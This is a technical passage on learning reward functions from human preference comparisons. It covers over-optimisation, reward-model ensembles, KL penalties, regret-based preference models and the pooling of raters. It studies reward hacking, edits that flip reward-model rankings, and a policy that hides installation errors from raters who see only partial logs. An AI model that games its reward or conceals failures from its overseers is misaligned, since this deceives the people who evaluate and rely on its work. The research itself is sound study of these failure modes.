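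When all the labels for a pair of responses agree, the training procedure determines the reward gap g between them. Adding a penalty of 0.05g² to the loss puts the minimum at a gap of 1.63, and a penalty ten times weaker puts it at 3.36. Stopping training early also limits the gap. If gradient descent acts directly on the gap, starting from zero, reaching 5 takes about 18 times as long as reaching 2. If all the gaps are too large by the same factor, developers can compensate by choosing a larger β, but this doesn't correct for some gaps growing faster than others, which may happen because the network learns the relevant features more easily.

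Whether repeated labels help depends on the labellers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people and always marked the response with the higher score as preferred. Repeating these labels adds nothing, because the same comparison always gets the same label. After their experiments, they rescaled the trained models' scores to fit a separate set of labels that expressed degrees of confidence. They note that the rescaling cannot affect best-of-n selection and probably would not have affected reinforcement learning, since their optimiser adjusts to the scale of the loss. But they ran nearly all their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When there is a penalty with a fixed coefficient β, scores that are too large weaken its effect.

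If people do sometimes disagree, comparing two responses with an intermediate one can measure a large gap between them with fewer judgments than repeatedly comparing them directly. Suppose people prefer A to B 95% of the time and B to C 95% of the time. Each gap is 2.94, so A leads C by 5.89, and people would choose C over A only about once in 360 comparisons. If people compared A and C directly a hundred times, there would be about a three in four chance that all the comparisons favored A.

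A network can also pool single answers about different pairs. Suppose 1,000 pairs differ in the same way, and 731 of the answers favour the same kind of response. A network that treats the pairs alike learns a gap of 1, whereas one that memorises them can increase all 1,000 gaps without limit, including the 269 that point the other way. Repeating the data is therefore a poor substitute for new data. When Gao and colleagues trained for four passes instead of one, the true reward after optimisation did not change, but one pass through four times as much data improved it substantially.

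### Responses outside the data

In the theorems about infinite data, the rewards of unreachable transitions can take any value, which is harmless because no policy can collect those rewards. A language model can produce any text, so every response is reachable, but people compare only a tiny share of them. In the comparison graph, an uncompared response is its own component, with its own free constant. The network still gives it a score, which depends on the network's initial weights and its training on other responses.

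If no compared pair has a list in only one response, training leaves the reward model's weight for lists roughly where it started. Most reward models start from a pretrained language model with a small new output layer. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, warn that such a model can inherit and amplify signals in the pretrained network that are unrelated to preference, such as length.

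Yang and colleagues split the network's internal representation into two parts. The score uses only the first part, and a second training signal removes information that predicts preferences from the second. They report less sensitivity to length and flattery. Still, if longer responses win more often in the data, length helps to predict the labels, and nothing in the training objective marks it as irrelevant. Comparisons between long and short responses of equal quality would provide evidence that length is irrelevant.

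Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much the scores of unfamiliar responses depend on chance. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. The copies of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. On held-out data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

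When selecting the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining chose differently more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue and at every size. Some of those cases may be near-ties, but models with different pretraining also scored the selected responses significantly lower than the model that selected them did. This gap persisted in larger models. During reinforcement learning, the models agreed less and less on how to rank the policy's responses to a prompt, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Prompt offsets cannot explain this decline in agreement because they do not affect rankings within a prompt.

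A response outside the training data may still look ordinary. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts from pairs that a reward model ranks correctly and searches for edits that reverse the ranking while preserving the meaning. One method repeatedly finds the words that most influence the score and has GPT-4o rephrase them, until the ranking flips. Another adds a warning to the end of the better response and a reassurance to the end of the worse one, though readers might not regard a warning as neutral. Both methods worked on recent reward models with top scores on standard benchmarks. The test set contains only pairs whose ranking flipped, so it shows that such edits exist but not how common they are.

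The same work then used edited pairs, labelled with the correct ranking, to train a small correction to the scores. For one 8-billion-parameter model tested on harmlessness data, the correction restored the right ranking for 81% of the pairs with appended sentences but only 20.5% of the paraphrased pairs. A sample of edited pairs covers paraphrases less well because they vary widely, whereas the appended sentences come from a fixed set of phrases.

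### Small average error, large regret

A policy's regret is the amount by which its true expected return falls short of the best possible. According to Lamparth, Fein and colleagues in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), by Fluri and colleagues, shows that a bound on a reward model's expected error cannot in general guarantee that the resulting policy has low regret.

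Suppose a reward model scores every response to a prompt correctly except one, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the test data. The best response has a true score of 1. The exception has a true score of −50, but the model scores it 2. The average error is 52/10,000, or 0.0052. A policy that maximises the learned score always produces the exception, so its regret is 51.

A small average error does limit regret if the test data contain every response often enough. Suppose each response makes up at least a fraction m of the data, and the average error is ε. The policy chooses the wrong response only if the model overrates that response, underrates the best one, or both. The regret is at most the sum of these two errors, which is at most ε/m. In the example, ε/m is 52.

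This guarantee is empty for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so m is at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. Any useful guarantee must assume something about how the network generalises or restrict how far the policy can move.

### Over-optimisation

Optimisation looks for high scores, so it finds overrated responses much more often than random testing does. Some of this happens even if the errors are pure chance. Let the learned score be the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with a learned score of x, the average true score is

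x · Var(true) / ( Var(true) + Var(noise) ).

If the two variances are equal, responses with a learned score of 4 have an average true score of 2. Selecting responses with higher learned scores still raises the average true score, but by less than the learned score rises. Gao and colleagues found that the true score eventually fell, so some of their models' errors must have been of another kind.

Their experiments, now four years old, used GPT-3 models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the true reward, and smaller ones learned from up to 90,000 of its comparisons. Gao and colleagues then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the true reward. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the results fitted two curves:

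best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d).

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The true reward generally peaked higher with larger reward models, and more data reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

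Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. DPO's log-ratio scores every response, including those nobody compared. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation curve for reinforcement learning also describes these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not reduce the over-optimisation.

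### How much optimisation the data support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. In the model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation s. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no evidence about the rest, whose expected reward is the average. At best, a policy can pick the highest-reward response among those compared.

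If a share p of all responses suits a given prompt, about 2pM of the compared responses are candidates. The highest of N normal draws is on average at most s√(2 log N) above the mean. A policy whose KL divergence from the initial policy is at most K also cannot gain more than s√(2K), however much data it has. The two limits combine into

gain ≤ s√( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Suppose p is 1%. The data limit the gain to 2.26s with 600 comparisons and to 4.17s with 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the limit. With 300,000 comparisons, raising K above 8.7 does not raise the limit further. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

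In this model, going beyond that amount is useless but not harmful. The ideal reward model gives every uncompared response the average score, so optimizing a policy against it does not favor those responses. Real networks give some unfamiliar responses high scores, and optimizing for those scores can lower the true reward.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, always with 300 comparisons per prompt. On 128 other prompts, they selected from up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest true reward each model reached. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, a curve proportional to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

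The evidence for the square root itself is weaker, because log M explained 99.0%. log M fitted slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels, while √(log M) fitted significantly better for the larger models with noiseless labels. The study used no human judgements and trained no policies by reinforcement learning.

Its design also shows how much a reward model depends on generalisation. Each response appeared in only one comparison, so the comparison graph for each prompt consisted of 300 unconnected pairs. The data alone did not rank responses from different pairs against each other, yet the trained models selected good responses to prompts they had never seen.

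### What a KL penalty can do

The formula for the best KL-regularised policy shows which errors the penalty guards against. Suppose a response has probability p under the reference policy, and the reward model overrates it so that it scores g points more than all the others. It makes up half of the policy's output when

g = β log( (1 − p)/p ).

For a response with probability 1 in 10,000, g has to reach 9.2β to raise that probability to half. The same formula applies to responses that share a feature. If 8% of the reference policy's responses contain a list, a bonus of 2.4β for lists raises their share to half. The penalty therefore protects poorly against a mistaken preference for a common feature, though it protects well against a single bizarre response. One-sided labels weaken the protection in both cases if they inflate g while β stays fixed.

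The penalty also measures distance from the reference policy, so it may not keep responses close to those that people compared. In the dialogue data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, a 52-billion-parameter model wrote the responses, while the policy was a different, much smaller model. Razin and colleagues' reward models were less accurate on the policy's own responses when trained only on other models' responses. Comparing responses from the current policy, as Christiano and colleagues did throughout training, directly addresses this gap in the data.

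Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping. The policy stopped at a smaller distance from the initial policy, but at any given distance the true reward was the same as without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping in time is still useful if developers can tell when the true reward is about to fall, but they can't tell from the learned score, which keeps rising past that point.

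### Ensembles

Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. If the models disagree about a response, the data probably do not determine its score, and a cautious rule for combining the scores can lower it. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. They also added a small penalty that pulled the two scores in each training pair toward a sum of zero, because the models' scores for the same prompt could otherwise differ by a constant.

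Ensembles of five reward models helped most when the members had different pretraining. On Reddit summaries with the largest models, best-of-n selection by the mean score of such an ensemble beat the initial policy 90% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% when the members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. How the members' scores were combined made little difference. With reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores for the policy sometimes fell as training went on, most often when the policy was trained with a single reward model and least often with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining.

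All the members of an ensemble can also make the same mistake. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's responses were lists with three of the five single reward models and with the ensemble. In the summary data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and training with the ensemble doubled the length of the policy's summaries. Reward models trained to reward factual accuracy led to short summaries that left out numbers, and ensembles helped little with this problem.

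An ensemble samples only the reward functions that a particular kind of network tends to learn. Many other functions fit the comparisons equally well, so agreement among the ensemble's members may reflect their shared architecture and training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves to regions where all the models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

Pretraining five models is expensive, so researchers have since looked for cheaper ensembles. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including models that share everything but their last layer, models that differ only in small added sets of weights, and a single model made by averaging the weights of several. These save money by sharing a pretrained network, but they lose the variety that comes from separate pretraining, which helped most in the 2023 experiments.

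### Correcting one bias at a time

Developers who know that a reward model overrates some feature can subtract points for it. Lamparth and colleagues tested this in 2026 by training a 3-billion-parameter language model with GRPO on a current reward model and deducting up to 8 points per 100 tokens.

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
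| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Training with a length penalty did not change accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but it made the model's stated confidence a worse guide to whether its answer was correct. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and argue that the policy made up for the lost reward by sounding more confident. Shorter answers also leave less room for reservations and reasoning, which could account for part of the effect.

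A fixed test set cannot reliably detect whether correcting a reward model strengthens another bias. In Theorem 3.9, Lamparth and colleagues keep the reward model, the correction, the true reward and the test data the same and change only the reference policy. Depending on that policy, the correction can raise the true reward with or without strengthening another bias, shift the policy to another bias without raising the true reward, or lower the true reward without such a shift. The test scores are identical in all four cases, even if the test uses the true reward, because the trained policies' responses are distributed differently from the test responses. Measuring the true reward and the other biases on the trained policies' responses distinguishes the cases (Theorem 3.10). Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none was published with all of this evidence.

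They also re-examined a published method for removing the correlation between length and score. Over all responses in one benchmark, the method cut the average size of the correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models ended up favouring shorter responses, and for three of those four the correlation was further from zero than before. The overall correlation can shrink while the within-prompt correlation grows because the overall figure also reflects differences in score level between prompts, which don't affect the best policy.

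### When the environment changes

People may also compare behaviour in one environment, such as a simulator, while the policy acts in another. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that if S′-redistribution of the reward does not affect the data, the data are compatible with any expected rewards wherever the transition probabilities differ between the two environments.

For each action, the rewards need only have the right average under the old probabilities and the chosen average under the new ones. These two linear equations always have a solution if the old and new probabilities differ, because two different distributions that both sum to 1 can't be multiples of each other. In the earlier example, where the chance of reaching Y instead of X rises from 50% to 90%, rewards of 127.25 for X and −125.25 for Y keep the old average at 1 but make the new one −100.

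Learning a reward that depends only on the state and action would remove this freedom, but the learned reward could still be wrong in the new environment. It would be 1 in both environments. If the true reward is 0 for reaching X and 2 for reaching Y, the correct value in the new environment is 1.8.

The theorem does not apply in general to noisy comparisons of trajectories, which show the difference in reward between the two trajectories. These comparisons leave potential shaping undetermined, but it remains harmless under new transition probabilities because the added terms cancel along any path. However, if the new environment makes previously unreachable transitions reachable, the policy can collect rewards that no comparison constrained. Skalse and colleagues note that when the original and new environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward depends mostly on the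 learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

Changing the discount factor can also make shaping harmful. In the earlier two-path example, A earned 0 and then 10, and B earned 5 and then 3. After shaping with gamma at 0.9, A earned 1.6 and then 6, and B earned 0.3 and then 6. Both reward functions fit the comparisons equally well at that discount factor. If gamma is 0.5, B is better under the original rewards, with a return of 6.5 to A's 5, but A is better under the shaped rewards, with 4.6 to B's 3.3.

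In ordinary text generation, a token always has the same effect on the text, so transition probabilities do not change. A new environment usually means new prompts, and the scores for these depend on how the reward model generalises. The theorem's distinction matters more for a language model that runs commands or searches the web, where the same action can have different results. If a command succeeds in every compared transcript, the comparisons do not determine the reward for what the model does after the command fails.

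## When people do not choose by return

We have assumed so far that people choose between two behaviours by comparing their returns, perhaps with noise. Kallus allows the curve that turns gaps into probabilities to be unknown, but the gaps are still differences in reward. Real people may instead judge the quality of the decisions, see only part of what happened, or disagree with each other about what is good. Each of these changes the function f that turns a reward function into choice probabilities, so it also changes the invariances. If a developer still fits scores as if people chose by return, the scores may measure something other than return.

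### Judging decisions by regret

Bradley Knox and co-authors worked out one alternative in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In their model, people prefer the fragment with less regret, which is the amount of achievable return that the agent gave up during the fragment. Write V\*(s) for the most the agent can expect to earn from state s onwards. If transitions are deterministic and gamma is 1, a fragment from s₀ to sₙ with return G has

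regret = V\*(s₀) − [ G + V\*(sₙ) ],

and people prefer the first of two fragments with probability σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

One of their illustrations uses two clips of a car near a brick wall. Suppose a crash has a reward of −10 and a scrape has a reward of −1. The first clip shows the car heading for the wall and ends just before an unavoidable crash. In the second, the car starts so close to the wall that it can't avoid scraping it, but it avoids a crash.

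| | Best possible from the start | Return in the clip | Best possible from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the wall | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Escaping with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

People who choose by return prefer the first clip 73% of the time, because nothing bad has happened in it yet, while those who choose by regret almost always prefer the second.

When transitions are random, a good decision can turn out badly, and the formula above would count that bad luck as regret. Knox and colleagues therefore define the regret of a step as V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), where Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. This is the negative of the optimal advantage A\*(s, a). Under this definition, buying a lottery ticket has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins.

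The two models agree when two trajectories start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. In that case V\*(s₀) cancels and V\*(sₙ) is zero, so the difference in regret is the difference in return. Finished responses to a single prompt meet these conditions if nothing follows them. For such data, the earlier results about prompt offsets and token rewards hold under either model.

### What regret reveals about the reward

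In the earlier two-path example, path A earned 0 and then 10, path B earned 5 and then 3, and gamma was 0.9. V\* is 9 at the start, 10 in A's middle state and 3 in B's.

| | Reward | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Path A, first step | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Path A, second step | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Path B, first step | 5 | 5 + 0.9 × 3 − 9 = −1.3 |
| Path B, second step | 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 |

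When comparing only the first steps, people who choose by return pick A's first step about 0.7% of the time. People who choose by regret pick it 78.6% of the time, the same rate as if they saw the whole paths.

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of all fragments of a given length are enough to recover the set of best policies. They prove in Theorem 3.1 that the regret model is identifiable. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only when every action in the fragment is optimal. A learned reward function that reproduces all the choice probabilities must rank the fragments by regret in the same order as the true reward function, so the same fragments have the lowest regret under both. These are the fragments that contain only optimal actions. Every optimal action appears in at least one of them, because the agent could take that action and then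 continue optimally. The two reward functions therefore have the same optimal actions in every state, and so the same best policies.

The proof uses only the order of the fragments, so it also works for people who never make mistakes. In the earlier choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble, suppose the gamble is equally likely to win or to lose 10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble is the better decision, and people who choose by regret prefer it even when they watch it lose. If a win is worth 9, they prefer the safe action even when they watch the gamble win. People who choose by return without mistakes make the same choices in both cases.

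The theorem recovers the best policies and not the reward function. A short argument shows what else is left open if people follow the logistic rule with a known noise level. Comparisons of single steps give the differences between all the advantages, and the highest advantage in every state is zero, which fixes their level. So the data determine A\* completely. If R and R′ have the same A\*, then, averaging over the next state,

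R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where Φ is V\* under R minus V\* under R′.

The two reward functions differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, both of which leave the best policies as they were.

Comparisons of fragments by return provide more information than this, since in theory they determine the reward of every possible transition. The extra information is useless for training in the same environment, but it can matter in a new one. People who judge decisions rate an action the same whichever outcome they see, so S′-redistribution of the reward does not change their choices, but it becomes harmful when transition probabilities change. In this respect, developers would be better off with people who choose by return.

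### The delivery experiment

To find out how people do choose, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. It loses 1 for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. Coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. Subjects recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk learned the rules, with rewards described as dollars, and played practice episodes. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step fragments, answering left, right, same or can't tell.

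Of the 143 subjects, 58 failed a comprehension test, and another 35 had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. Removing them left 50 subjects and 1,812 preferences. The table shows how well each model predicted preferences held out from fitting, measured by the usual loss.

| Model of choice | Loss |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 |
| Return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Weighted mix of start value, return and end value | 0.548 |

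Neither theory predicts individual answers well. A loss of 0.620 means the actual answers were typically given a probability of 54%, and a loss of 0.573 means 56%. In the last model, with the weight on return set to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 on the value of the final state and −0.53 on the value of the starting state. The return model would make both weights 0, and the regret model would make them 1 and −1. People cared about where the van ended up almost as much as the regret model predicts, but only about half as much as it predicts about where the van had started. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved none of the predictions.

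Knox and colleagues also learned reward functions from these preferences and computed the best policy for each. With about 180 or more preferences, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often.

The comparison would have been less close on the data they first collected, where the return model always produced policies worse than random driving. Both fragments in each of those pairs had the same number of moves before any ending, so the data could not determine the return model's penalty for each move. To help the return model, they then collected a second batch that included fragments ending at different times. The early failure was thus at least partly due to this free constant, so it is weak evidence about how people choose.

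Other features of the design limit how far the results apply to ordinary labellers. The study excluded almost two thirds of the subjects, and the first batch deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. The subjects had also just learned the rewards from the experimenters. A labeller who doesn't know what optimal behaviour looks like cannot judge how far a clip falls short of it, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is weaker where people lack expertise.

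### An advantage function mistaken for a reward

Most developers fit reward models on the assumption that people choose by return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, by largely the same group, examines what these models learn if people actually choose by regret. The loss has the same form under both assumptions, except that sums of advantages replace sums of rewards, so the network fits whichever quantity people used. If they used regret, it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function, A\*, which developers then treat as a reward.

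If the approximation were perfect, this mistake would do no harm. In every state, the best action would have a reward of zero and all the others less than zero. A policy could collect at most zero in total, and only by always taking optimal actions, so the best policies would be the original ones whatever discount factor the developer uses. A\* equals the true reward shaped with V\* as the potential, averaged over next states, and V\* is the ideal potential for fast learning. In the two-path example, an agent trained on the advantages learns from the first step that path B is worse by 1.3.

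This is the best argument for using the return model. The method finds good policies if people choose by return, and it can also find them if people choose by regret. It also avoids having to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which the regret model requires because fitting a reward function depends on V\* and Q\* for a reward that changes at every training step. Knox and colleagues approximated these values with precomputed policies, and they say this may be hard in complex tasks.

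However, a learned A\* is not exact, and the return model's loss does not force the highest value in each state to be zero. It might be 0.5 in one state and −0.3 in another. Planning with such values can lead an agent to seek or avoid the end of an episode for no good reason, just as the constant shifts described earlier can. In tests on 90 small grid worlds, subtracting each state's highest value from the values of all its actions removed the problem completely.

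Knox and colleagues nevertheless advise against this correction, because it can change the best policy if people did choose by return. In the two-path example, subtracting the highest reward in each state turns the first-step rewards of 0 and 5 into −5 and 0 and makes both second-step rewards zero, so the corrected rewards favor path B, although path A has the higher return. They prefer the earlier remedy, in which the compared fragments include zero-reward steps from after an episode ends. In 30 grid worlds, this moved the highest values closer to zero but not all the way to it. A developer who is confident that people chose by regret can skip planning and take the action with the highest output in each state.

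### One reply in a longer conversation

The same paper reinterprets how developers train chatbots. In systems such as ChatGPT, people compare single replies, and training treats each reply as a complete problem, although the conversation continues. This amounts to setting gamma to zero between turns. Under the return model, that choice is hard to justify, and developers cannot infer the right gamma from comparisons of single replies because those comparisons include no later reward to discount.

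Suppose a user asks a vague question. One reply guesses what the user means, which is worth 2 now and nothing later. Another asks for clarification, which is worth nothing now but leads to an answer worth 3 on the next turn. Labellers who count only the reply itself prefer the guess 88% of the time. Labellers who choose by regret prefer the clarifying question 73% of the time, because the guess gives up 1 point overall. A policy trained to give the highest-scoring reply will guess if the scores come from the first group's choices and ask if they come from the second's, although asking is better for the conversation as a whole.

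If labellers choose by regret, the usual training is already correct, because the score of a reply includes its consequences. Knox and colleagues regard this as the more consistent account of methods that have worked well. But their evidence about how people choose comes from the delivery game, and a labeller reading one reply may not think about later turns at all. Asking labellers to compare whole conversations, or to say which reply would lead to a better conversation, would make the training depend less on what they happen to imagine.

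Developers cannot rely on either reading to add up scores over several turns, because the scores at each turn can still shift by an arbitrary constant. Under the regret model, the best possible reply should score zero, which would fix the constant, but finding that reply is no easier than the original problem.

### A regret model with a KL penalty

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, bring the idea to direct preference optimisation. They argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue, and that the likely continuation depends on who wrote it. Their regret therefore compares the best possible value with the value of taking a step and then letting the original writer, a policy μ, continue:

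regret = V\*(s) − Q^μ(s, a) = −β log( π\*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + βD.

Here D is the expected divergence of μ from the best policy π\* over the steps that follow, with later steps discounted. The first term is DPO's token reward with its sign reversed, and the second penalizes a writer who is likely to diverge from π\* later. If β is 1 and two steps have the same log-ratio, but D is 0 for one writer and 2 for the other, people prefer the first writer's step 88% of the time.

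Potential shaping with Φ lowers V\*(s) and Q^μ(s, a) by the same Φ(s), so this regret does not change. Kim and colleagues present this as an advantage over methods that must choose a level for the reward, such as GRPO with its group mean. The advantage over DPO is smaller, because shaping already cancels there between finished responses to the same prompt.

With the new term, return and regret also no longer agree for finished responses. Two responses with the same return can have different regrets because their writers would have continued differently from some earlier point. The two models agree only if the writer was already following the best policy, in which case D is zero and the objective is the same as DPO's. Whether labellers who have read a finished response still mark it down for how its writer would have continued from an earlier point is an empirical question.

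The experiments don't answer this question, because no people took part. GPT-5-mini scored the general chat responses, and a program checked the mathematics answers. When a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on about 16,000 chat pairs, the method had a length-corrected win rate of 36.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.9% for DPO and 34.7% for KTO, an older method that trains on good and bad responses without comparing them in pairs. KTO was ahead by 30.4% to 27.1% on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, and it was also ahead with a model of 4 billion parameters.

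In the mathematics tests, Kim and colleagues tuned training settings only for their own methods, which used a learning rate ten times that of the others. They also cut the last 16 to 80 tokens off correct solutions and trained DPO to prefer the complete versions. This raised DPO's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 72.6% to 77.7%, while their own method stayed at about 80% with or without the extra pairs. They conclude that their method already builds in a preference for complete solutions. The gain for DPO is hard to interpret, because they report 77.3% for the same small model in their main results, without any extra pairs.

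### Raters who see only part of what happened

Models of choice by return and by regret both assume that people know what the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, published in 2024 by Leon Lang and co-authors, drops this assumption. In its model, a rater sees an observation, such as a log or camera view, forms a belief about which trajectory produced it, and chooses according to the expected return under that belief.

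Suppose an agent tries to install a program. The installation can succeed, with a return of 4. It can fail with an error message in the log, with a return of 0. Or it can fail after the agent has switched off error messages, with a return of −1, because the user will run into trouble later. Raters see only the log, which looks clean in the first and third cases. On seeing a clean log, they believe that there is a 90% chance that the installation succeeded and a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure. To them, a clean log is worth

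0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−1) = 3.5,

so they prefer it to a log with an error 97% of the time.

A developer who assumes that raters saw everything will learn to score both success and hidden failure 3.5 above open failure. When the installation cannot succeed, the highest-scoring policy hides the error, which is the worst of the three outcomes. More comparisons of the same kind only make the developer more certain of the wrong scores. Policy optimisation is not robust to this error, because the raters' mistake changes the order of the outcomes and optimisation then favours the hidden failures they misjudge.

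Modelling the raters' beliefs correctly removes the false certainty but may not remove the ambiguity. With open failure at 0, the comparisons now give one equation,

0.9 × G(success) + 0.1 × G(hidden failure) = 3.5,

with two unknowns. Returns of 4 and −1 satisfy it, and so do 3 and 8. With the second pair, the best policy hides a failure even when it could have succeeded. In general, lowering the return of success by any amount and raising that of hidden failure by nine times as much has no effect on the raters' choices. This is an invariance of the comparisons that the best policy does not share. Lang and co-authors find that feedback of this kind sometimes determines the return up to a constant, and that in other realistic cases some ambiguity remains however much of it there is.

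Raters could supply the missing equation by inspecting the complete record for just one kind of pair, comparing a success with a hidden failure often enough to estimate the choice probability. The equation also has only one solution, with success at 4, if the developer knows that hiding a failure is exactly 1 point worse than admitting it. The result then depends on that assumption and on an accurate model of what raters believe, which may change during training. Once raters learn that half of all clean logs conceal a failure, a clean log is worth only 1.5 to them, and anyone using a model fitted to their earlier beliefs will misinterpret their new choices.

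### Raters with different aims

Developers usually pool the answers of many raters and fit one score to them. Even if each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, the pool may not. Suppose a user asks for a recipe, and answer A leaves out an allergy warning that answer B includes. Six raters in ten have no allergies and find A better by 3 points. The other four find B better by 10. The share of choices that go to A is

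0.6 × σ(3) + 0.4 × σ(−10) = 0.572,

so the fitted score puts A ahead by 0.29. Averaged over the raters, B is better by 2.2 points. The logistic curve flattens out for large gaps, so a rater who cares a great deal counts for little more than one who cares moderately.

*Distributional Preference Learning*, published in 2023 by Anand Siththaranjan and co-authors, identifies the rule that pooled scores follow. As Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, summarise it, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often they beat the others on average. A short proof covers the case in which people compare all pairs equally often. Setting the gradient of the loss to zero for response i gives

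Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ P(i preferred to j).

The right-hand side is i's total success against all responses, counting one half for i against itself. The left-hand side rises with rᵢ, so a response with more total success gets a higher score.

This makes a response's score depend on which other responses people compared. Suppose three raters in five rank the responses A, B, C, the other two rank them B, C, A, and none of them makes mistakes. If the data contain only A and B, A wins 60% of the comparisons and its fitted score is 0.41 higher than B's. Adding comparisons with C reverses the order, even though no rater's opinion of A or B has changed. A beats B and C 60% of the time each, while B beats A 40% of the time and C always, for an average of 70%. B's fitted score is now 0.31 higher than A's, so the model predicts that people choose A over B 42% of the time, when they actually do so 60% of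 the time.

Pooling can also produce a cycle that no scores fit, even if no single rater's preferences are circular. If three raters rank the responses A, B, C, then B, C, A, and then C, A, B, two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The loss is lowest when all three responses get equal scores. Dong and colleagues show that a reward model with crude features misses real preferences between responses it cannot tell apart. Richer features remove this error but expose more cycles that no scores can fit. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, an intermediate number of features often gave the lowest total loss.

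These errors change the relative scores of responses to the same prompt, so subtracting a baseline or adjusting β does not correct them. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters doesn't help either. A pooled probability of 0.572 could come from the two groups of raters in the recipe example, or from raters who all think A is better by 0.29. The pooled comparisons are identical in both cases, but B is the right choice in the first and A in the second.

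Recording who made each comparison would separate the two cases, provided that each rater, or each group of similar raters, makes enough of them. When the source of disagreement is unknown, Siththaranjan and co-authors propose fitting a distribution of possible scores to each response instead of a single number. In the recipe example, a wide spread for answer A would show that some people may find it much worse than its average score suggests. Developers could then rank responses by the low end of the range.

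Even complete records would not determine what the average should be, because the gap inferred from a rater's choices depends on how consistently the rater is assumed to choose. If the raters with allergies were twice as consistent as the developer assumes, their true gap would be 5 points instead of 10. B would then be ahead by 0.2 on average instead of 2.2, and if those raters were slightly more consistent still, A would be ahead. Adding up different people's preferences requires a common unit, which each person's separate comparisons do not provide.
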